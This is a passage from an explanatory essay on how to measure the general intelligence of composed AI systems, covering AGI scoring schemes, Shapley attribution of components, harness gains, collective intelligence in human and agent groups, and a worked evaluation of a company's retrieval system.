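The reply works for short projects but is less convincing at the top of the scale. Ngo says a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because longer projects almost always split into subtasks that don't need the full context. Another commenter points out that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics takes longer than a year. If the test contains only established tasks, the scale can therefore overrate a system like the earlier collection of 10,000 narrow systems, which covers every current job but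 can't learn a new one.

### A score for ten mental abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their tests on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, ten of which count equally toward the score. A system with full marks on all ten scores 100%, which counts as AGI.

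| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

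Several generations of models have appeared since GPT-5, so these totals are out of date, but they show when routing is useless. A perfect router between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would score 57%, the same as GPT-5 alone, because GPT-4 isn't better at anything on the list. No router could raise the score for storing memories above zero, because both models score zero on it. In the law and chemistry example, routing raises the same kind of average from 50 to 90 because the models have opposite strengths.

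Human intelligence tests can also mislead when applied to composed systems. Legg and Hutter warned that such tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker isn't a collection of specialised programs for common test questions, which is safe for people but not for computers. An engineer could connect one program for number sequences, another for shapes and a third for verbal analogies, and the system might do well on the test while being almost useless for anything else.

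Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this by specifying the kinds of task a system must be able to do, rather than a fixed set of questions. Testers can write new examples or use the best tests available at the time. New questions would catch a program that had memorised old ones. They would be less effective at catching a program that was good at every sort of number sequence but couldn't use that skill anywhere else.

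### Does an average hide a missing ability?

GPT-5 scored 57% although it couldn't store new long-term memories at all. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an arithmetic mean lets strengths make up for weaknesses that would cripple a system in practice. He replaces it with a family of averages. If a system has scores *s₁* to *sₙ*, its average for the exponent *p* is

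*[(s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n]^(1/p)*

With *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the lowest score as *p* goes to minus infinity. Fourati's coherence score is the average of the formula's results for *p* between −1 and 1. The law and chemistry example shows its effect.

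| | Either model alone | Random router | Router right 80% of the time | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 | 74 | 90 |
| Geometric mean | 30 | 50 | 74 | 90 |
| Harmonic mean | 18 | 50 | 74 | 90 |
| Coherence score | 31.5 | 50 | 74 | 90 |

An 80% router raises the arithmetic mean by about half but more than doubles the coherence score. The larger increase seems fair, since the system has lost a serious weakness.

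The random router's higher coherence score is harder to defend. The router picks a model by tossing a coin, so it scores 50 on both subjects, and the coherence score rises from 31.5 to 50. But the router has added no knowledge, and half of the answers come from a model that is bad at the subject. Fourati's measure rewards balance between subjects, and mixing good and bad answers within each subject is enough to create that balance. This problem is specific to systems with several parts, and it could mislead a developer into thinking that a poor router had made the system more general.

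On Fourati's scale, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 24%. He argues that these figures are more realistic because they are close to the models' results on other difficult tests. For example, versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, because a model's score on a test depends on how hard the test's designers made the questions.

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros, such as GPT-5's for memory, with a tiny positive number. With a floor of one millionth of full marks, GPT-5's geometric mean across the ten scores in the table is about 15%, close to the 16% he reports. With a floor of 1%, it would be 39%. Fourati describes the floor as a minimum detectable level of ability, but no ordinary test could detect a millionth of full marks. The exact score of any system with a zero therefore depends largely on an arbitrary choice of floor.

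His general point about weaknesses still holds. If a developer added a memory part that raised GPT-5's score for storing memories from 0 to 30 out of 100, the arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 60%, but the geometric mean would rise from about 15% to 54%. When one missing ability holds back everything else, a mediocre part that supplies it can be worth more than an excellent part that duplicates an existing strength. The arithmetic mean doesn't show this, but it does have the advantage that a system with a gap in any ability can't reach the 100% that Hendrycks and colleagues require for AGI.

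### Profiles instead of a single score

We can avoid choosing an average by keeping each result separate. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), does this for ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

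Testers give the system a wide range of tasks that it hasn't seen before and that an independent organisation has checked. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They then work out, for each faculty, what percentage of these adults the system beats.

If the scores in the example are percentages of this kind, each model is below the human median in one subject, which is a serious weakness. The perfect router and the 80% router are above the median in both subjects, which Burnell and colleagues take as a sign that a system will do well in many real situations. The random router is exactly at the median, which also seems too generous, so a profile needs a measure of consistency as much as the levels of AGI do.

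The framework has an unusual advantage for composed systems because it includes metacognition, which covers knowing one's own abilities and controlling how one uses them. A router needs this kind of knowledge about the system's parts, so a test of metacognition could reveal a poor router even if the parts were good enough for the system to do well on everything else.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools or modules. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, the components may be impossible to separate, and results for the model alone wouldn't predict how the product performs. They add that the human brain has modules too.

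They accept that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, and that tools can hide a missing ability. If a system can search the internet during a history test, for example, the test no longer measures its memory. They would at least give the human participants the same tools, but testers would still have to decide for each faculty whether to allow tools.

### The AGI claims of autumn 2026

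These differences became important in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the release as the start of the AGI era and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither gave a definition, test or threshold for AGI.

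AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed. It found strong evidence for some abilities, but also that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the proposed components of general intelligence. Astra solved almost all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, but OpenAI reported lower scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business tasks that involve several applications.

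The best evidence on Chollet's scale was Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score with OpenAI's harness, but the ARC Prize Foundation didn't claim that Astra was AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the organisers had said from the beginning that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI, because the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

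The claim has less support on scales that require breadth. Live Science reports that Astra scored the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a combined index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Astra fell in the rankings on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and did worse than its predecessor at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. It could still rank high on the levels of AGI, which are based on comparisons with people rather than with earlier models. But a claim of general intelligence needs evidence from all the important abilities, not just new records in a few.

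Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, answered Huang with a test that he and the researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. It has ten very different tasks, and Marcus and Brundage would count success on eight as strong evidence of generality. This threshold is stricter than Ngo's "most", but a system could still meet it while failing completely at two tasks, which would greatly lower its score on Fourati's measure.

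Aguilera Briones had used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to examine a similar claim, that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under the levels of AGI, the psychological tests or Chollet's definition, and there was too little evidence to apply definitions based on replacing workers. One person chose and scored all the definitions, so the details are open to dispute. But the exercise explains how people can agree on what a system did and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

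Later models narrowed the gaps, but whether they count as AGI is still disputed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 arguably comes close if AGI means matching most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but that definition leaves out physical work and most complete jobs. In one trial, the model chose a research question about the fees for registering a company, found the data and wrote a paper, while other agents criticised the drafts. It answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything, so the paper grew to 182 pages. The critics made the system more thorough, but no part of it could judge when to stop adding material.

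The Astra debate also raised a question about composition. Within days of the release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable, unreleased model had produced the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. AGI Society warned against crediting Astra with abilities that several systems had shown together. A system containing both models, with a router that selected the right one for each task, could have been credited with the combined abilities. But it would have been a different system from Astra, and its place on any of these scales would have depended on tests of the two models working together.

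## Measuring what the composition itself contributes

A composed system's score on a scale of intelligence doesn't show how much comes from one model and how much from combining the parts. To find out, researchers can remove and recombine the parts, or test a whole group as one test-taker.

### Dividing a score among the parts

Suppose a model alone scores 30 on a test, its harness alone scores 0, and the two together score 90. The simplest way to measure each part's contribution is ablation, or removing one part at a time and recording how far the score falls. Removing the harness lowers the score by 60 points, and removing the model lowers it by 90. These losses add up to 150, more than the system's score of 90, because both include the 60 points that need the model and harness together.

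Ablation can also undervalue components. If two checkers catch the same mistakes, removing either one changes nothing, so each gets a value of zero, even though removing both might ruin the system.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids both problems. We add the parts one at a time, record how much each one raises the score, and average each part's increase over all possible orders.

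| Order | Model adds | Harness adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 30 | 60 |
| Harness first | 90 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 30 |

For a system with *n* parts, the share of part *i* is

*φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]*

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other parts, |*S*| is the number of parts in *S*, and *v* is the score. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before part *i*. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes Shapley's method as the unique fair way to divide the gains of cooperation. "Fair" is a technical term here and means, among other things, that the shares add up to the total and that a part which never changes the score gets nothing.

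In the example, the rule gives each part half of the 60 points that need both. This convention is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether a better model would help more than a better harness.

### Components that lower the score

With five components, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations to test. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all of them for an agent with a small, 8-billion-parameter language model. The table shows the Shapley values on 100 school mathematics problems.

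| Component | Shapley value, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tool use | +19.4 |
| Reflection | +6.5 |
| Reasoning | +2.3 |
| Memory | +1.5 |
| Planning | −5.7 |

The agent solved 24% of the problems with all five components and 42% without planning. Planning's contribution measured by ablation is therefore −18 points, three times its Shapley value. The Shapley value is less negative because it also averages over smaller combinations of components, in which planning did less harm. The ablation figure is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to remove planning from the full agent.

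The five values add up to the full 24 points, which implies that the agent with none of the components scored about zero. The shares might be quite different for an agent whose bare model could already solve many of the problems. They also change with the task. On a set of questions that require several linked facts, the value of memory was slightly negative and the value of reflection was close to zero.

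*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) is more optimistic about predicting what will work. It measures planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules and reports that combining those with high Shapley values led to predictable gains.

Testing every combination of components soon becomes impractical, since 20 components have over a million combinations. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a method that needs only one run. A language model traces which earlier statements each later statement relied on, and the method divides credit among the agents that produced them. Under certain conditions, the result equals the ordinary Shapley value. But a trace shows only what the system used, not what it would have done without that information. If the company's writer quotes a memo for a fact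 it could have supplied without the memo, the retriever still gets credit.

### How much does a harness add?

A language model can't do a long task without a harness, the software that calls it, so a harness's measured contribution depends on which other harness we compare it with. *Harness-1* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on search tasks with three harnesses and measured recall, the share of relevant documents that the agent found and kept. Recall was 51.1% with a minimal loop, 80.7% with the harness of an earlier system, and 84.9% with the paper's own harness. The new harness adds about 34 percentage points over the minimal loop, but only about 4 over the earlier harness.

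The model also affects how much the choice of harness matters. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on software tasks, depending on the harness. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%. This may mean that better models depend less on the harness, but the Opus range covers fewer harnesses and mixes two models.

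Even a gain over a good baseline may not come from a better design. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) separates gains from automatically improved harnesses into overfitting, extra computation and a remainder. Suppose a revised harness gains 12 points on the tasks its developers used to improve it but only 8 on new tasks, and the old harness gains 5 on the new tasks when it gets the same extra computation. Then 4 points were overfitting, 5 came from extra computation, and at most 3 reflect an improvement that might carry over to other tasks.

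### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a history test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If adding something to a model trained with compute *C* makes it do as well as an unaided model trained with compute *C′*, the gain is *C′/C*.

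They applied it to published results for many techniques, most of which had a gain above 5. The table shows three of them.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, share of original | Cost of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to use tools such as a calculator | Over 20 on some tests | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
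| Agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |

The unit measures only training compute, so a system can show a large gain and still need a great deal of compute to run. The last two techniques might not beat a single model that uses the same amount of compute at run time.

When no suitable larger model exists, the gain has to be estimated from a curve fitted to scores at different amounts of training compute. In one of Davidson and colleagues' cases, 200 times as much compute raised a score by 20 points. If the score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point improvement is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute. This method can give absurd results when it extrapolates far beyond the fitted data. If ten times the compute adds 15 points, the harness that adds 60 points in the earlier example is equivalent to 10,000 times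 the compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.2 million times for one combination of techniques, and considered some of their figures implausibly high.

The gain is also meaningless when the bare model can't do the task at all, which is when composition matters most. For example, a model can't run chemistry experiments without access to laboratory equipment.

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* used this measure to estimate a gain of about 10 for early models trained to reason at length, with a plausible range of 1 to 100. These models also write far more tokens per answer, so part of the gain comes from extra computation when they run. There doesn't seem to be a comparable survey of the harnesses and teams of agents in use in 2026. Eli and Joel's *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* reports only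 preliminary work.

### A common factor in human groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a single factor called general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups. They studied 699 people, who worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. In the first of two studies, one factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in the groups' scores.

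If *k* tasks all have the same correlation *r* with each other, the main factor accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variation. With five tasks, that share is 20% even when the tasks are unrelated, and the 43% share corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.29 between tasks.

*The Most Intelligent Groups Aren’t Just a Bunch of Smart People* (Government Executive, 2014), an article by one of the researchers, says the collective intelligence factor was only moderately correlated with the members' average intelligence. It adds that the same things predict the intelligence of face-to-face and online groups. But *Not As Smart As We Think* (Barlow and Dennis, 2016) found no such factor in groups that communicated by computer. A group's ability to do well on different tasks may therefore depend on how its members communicate.

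A later meta-analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and 5,279 people. It supported the collective intelligence factor and found that how a group worked together predicted that factor better than its members' individual skill did. Woolley co-wrote the meta-analysis, so it isn't a fully independent check.

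### An intelligence test for groups of agents

*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) proposed a framework for testing groups of machines. In *Factors of Collective Intelligence* (2016), Chmait, Dowe and colleagues gave such groups a practical test derived from the theory of universal intelligence. Agents move around a grid in which a "Good" object and an "Evil" object follow repeating paths. At each step, an agent gains 1 point for sharing a cell with Good and half a point for being next to it, and loses the same amounts for Evil. A group's score is the average per agent per step, so a larger group doesn't score higher just because it has more agents.

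The simplest agents were local searchers, which look at their own and neighbouring cells and move to the one with the highest reward. Chmait and colleagues ran each test 1,000 times for 50 steps. They express in bits how hard the objects are to find, and these values correspond to the grid sizes below.

| Agent or group of ten | 10 × 10 grid | 20 × 20 grid | 30 × 30 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One local searcher | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
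| Group that leaves signals for neighbours | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Group led by the agent that sees the best reward | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Group that pools what it sees | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Group that follows an expert when one is near | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Expert that knows Good's future path | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

In the small grid, following the expert worked best. In the large one, few agents got close enough to the expert to follow it, and pooling observations raised the score to five times that of a lone searcher. So a ranking of the groups from one grid would have been wrong in another.

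In a further experiment, every agent started next to Good, and groups of local searchers did no better than lone ones, so cooperation had helped them find Good but not stay with it. The groups also had more information, since ten agents can see up to 90 cells and a lone agent sees nine. The comparison doesn't show how well one agent would do if it could see ten times as many cells.

Averaging the members' scores can hide a group's best results. In groups arranged as a tree, the agents at the top received information from those below and scored well, but about half the agents were at the bottom and received nothing, so the average was low. For a system that gives the user a single answer, such as the company's retriever, writer and checker, scoring that answer makes more sense.

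### Groups of language models

*When Agents Disagree* (2026) cites an attempt to identify a collective intelligence factor in groups of language models. Such studies have to separate the effect of working as a group from the ability of the underlying model. If half the groups use a strong model and half use a weak one, the groups with the strong model will probably do better on every task, so a common factor would appear even if working together achieved nothing.

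*Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) separately varied the model and the way the agents were organised, using eight language models on 25 simulated wildfire tasks. Both mattered, and larger models didn't always make better groups. The relative benefit of better organisation was similar across the models, with no statistically significant difference. If this holds more widely, developers could measure the benefit of a way of organising agents with a cheap model and expect about the same relative gain with an expensive one.

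*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) proposes three levels of performance for a group of agents. The group must beat a single agent, then a majority vote with the same amount of computation, and finally pass@n, another name for the coverage of *n* separate attempts. If five agents working alone solve 60% of the problems between them, the group has to solve more than 60%. Even perfect selection among their separate answers couldn't achieve that, so reaching this level is good evidence that working together produced something new. The paper reports that groups can reach it, using less than half the tokens when a prompt describes their organisation, but it calls the token comparison only descriptive.

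Connecting many agents does not by itself make them perform better. *Superminds Test* (2026) put 2,158 questions to MoltBook, a platform where AI agents post and comment. GPT-5.2 alone answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%, but MoltBook's agents answered only 0.19% correctly individually and 0.14% jointly. These last two figures amount to about four questions and three, so the difference is too small to be meaningful. The main problem was that the agents hardly worked together, as 98.4% of the posts got no comments. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well they could have reasoned if they had.

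### Synergy as shared information

Information theory offers a way to detect cooperation without setting a pass mark. Suppose two agents each write down a random 0 or 1, and we want to know whether the two digits match. Either digit alone tells us nothing, but together they settle the question. All the information is synergy, which exists only in the combination. If both agents had instead written the same correct answer, the information would be redundant, because either copy is enough. In general, what two sources *X₁* and *X₂* reveal about *Y* splits into

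*I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy*

The example also shows that synergy isn't the same as ability, since two coin tosses have it.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied such measures to groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), the agents couldn't see each other's guesses or the size of the group, and learned only whether the group was too high or too low. If all ten raise their guesses by the same large amount after hearing "too low", the group may overshoot, so the agents need different roles as well as a common goal.

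One set of groups got plain instructions. In a second set, the agents had different personas, and in a third, they had personas and also had to think about what the others might do. The plain groups showed strong synergy over time but little alignment. Synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination (p = 0.014). This fits the idea that a group needs both shared aims and different roles, but it is a modest result from one simple game. For now, measuring synergy can help explain why a group succeeds, but it can't replace testing the group's performance.

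### Would anyone notice a patchwork AGI?

A general intelligence spread over many companies' agents might have no single owner to test it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not immediately recognise such a patchwork AGI. Their main criterion for recognising one is that a network routinely solves tasks that none of its agents can solve alone, across a wide enough range of abilities.

This is difficult to establish. Testers would have to test every agent alone, ideally with a budget as large as the whole network's. Twenty agents can form 1,048,555 groups of two or more, so testers would have to concentrate on the groups that actually form. They would also have to choose one of the disputed scales to decide what range is wide enough.

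Tomašev and colleagues suggest three things to monitor:

- **The hardest tasks that the best groups can do.** Testers could observe this with regular tests on new tasks. They would have to give the same tasks to the best single model each time, because a better model could cause the same rise as better cooperation.
- **How often new collaborations produce new abilities.** This depends on what counts as new. If a translator and a lawyer handle a foreign lease together for the first time, we could call it a new ability or a combination of two old ones. A list of tasks fixed in advance would make the count consistent, but it would miss any ability not on the list.
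- **Stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily.** Tomašev and colleagues call these "intelligence cores". Finding them requires message records from every company involved and a way to follow agents that their operators copy, delete or restart. Heavy traffic also proves little, since two agents stuck in a loop can exchange thousands of messages.

Testers could still use communication records to decide what to examine. On MoltBook, the lack of replies made collective problem-solving unlikely before anyone had graded an answer.

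### Assessing the company's system

The company that answers questions about its files can test its system much more easily. The numbers in this example are invented, but the procedure would work for a real system.

**Fixing the boundary.** The system includes the retriever, the writer, the checker, their instructions, the index of documents and a limit of three drafts per question. The company freezes all of these before anyone writes the test questions.

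When each part is tested alone, the retriever finds the necessary documents for 80% of questions. The writer gets 90% of drafts right when it has those documents and none right when it doesn't. The checker accepts 95% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones. If each retry is independent of the last, we can predict the whole system's results from these figures.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
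| Retriever and writer only | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| With the checker and up to three drafts | 78% | 12% | 10% |

The checker raises the share of right answers by only 6 points but lowers the share of wrong ones by 16, so its contribution depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

In the test, the system gets 74% right instead of the calculated 78%. With 800 questions, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the parts probably don't work together as well as assumed. One likely reason is that the writer repeats its mistakes when it tries again.

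The company gives its strongest single model the same documents, a search tool and the same average budget per question. If the model can't use the whole budget, the company should report that too.

To test the system on new tasks, people who haven't worked on it write 200 questions in each of four fields. The technical manuals come from a business the company has just bought, so the developers have never seen them.

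When a composed system and a single model answer the same *n* questions, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right contribute to the difference in accuracy. If the composed system alone is right on *b* questions and the single model alone on *c*, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. Its 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

| Field | Composed system | Single model | Only composed system right | Only single model right | Difference in points |
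|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 84% | 75% | 30 | 12 | +9 ± 6 |
| Staff rules | 79% | 76% | 24 | 18 | +3 ± 6 |
| Accounts | 67% | 76% | 12 | 30 | −9 ± 6 |
| Technical manuals | 66% | 65% | 21 | 19 | +1 ± 6 |
| All questions | 74% | 73% | 87 | 79 | +1 ± 3 |

The two are about equally good on average, but the composed system is probably better on contracts and probably worse on accounts. This may be because the accounts questions need figures from twelve monthly reports and the retriever returns only a few, while the single model can keep searching. The company could check this by giving the writer all twelve reports. It could also send accounts questions to the single model, but that would create a new system, which would have to be tested on new questions because the company would have used the old ones to design it.
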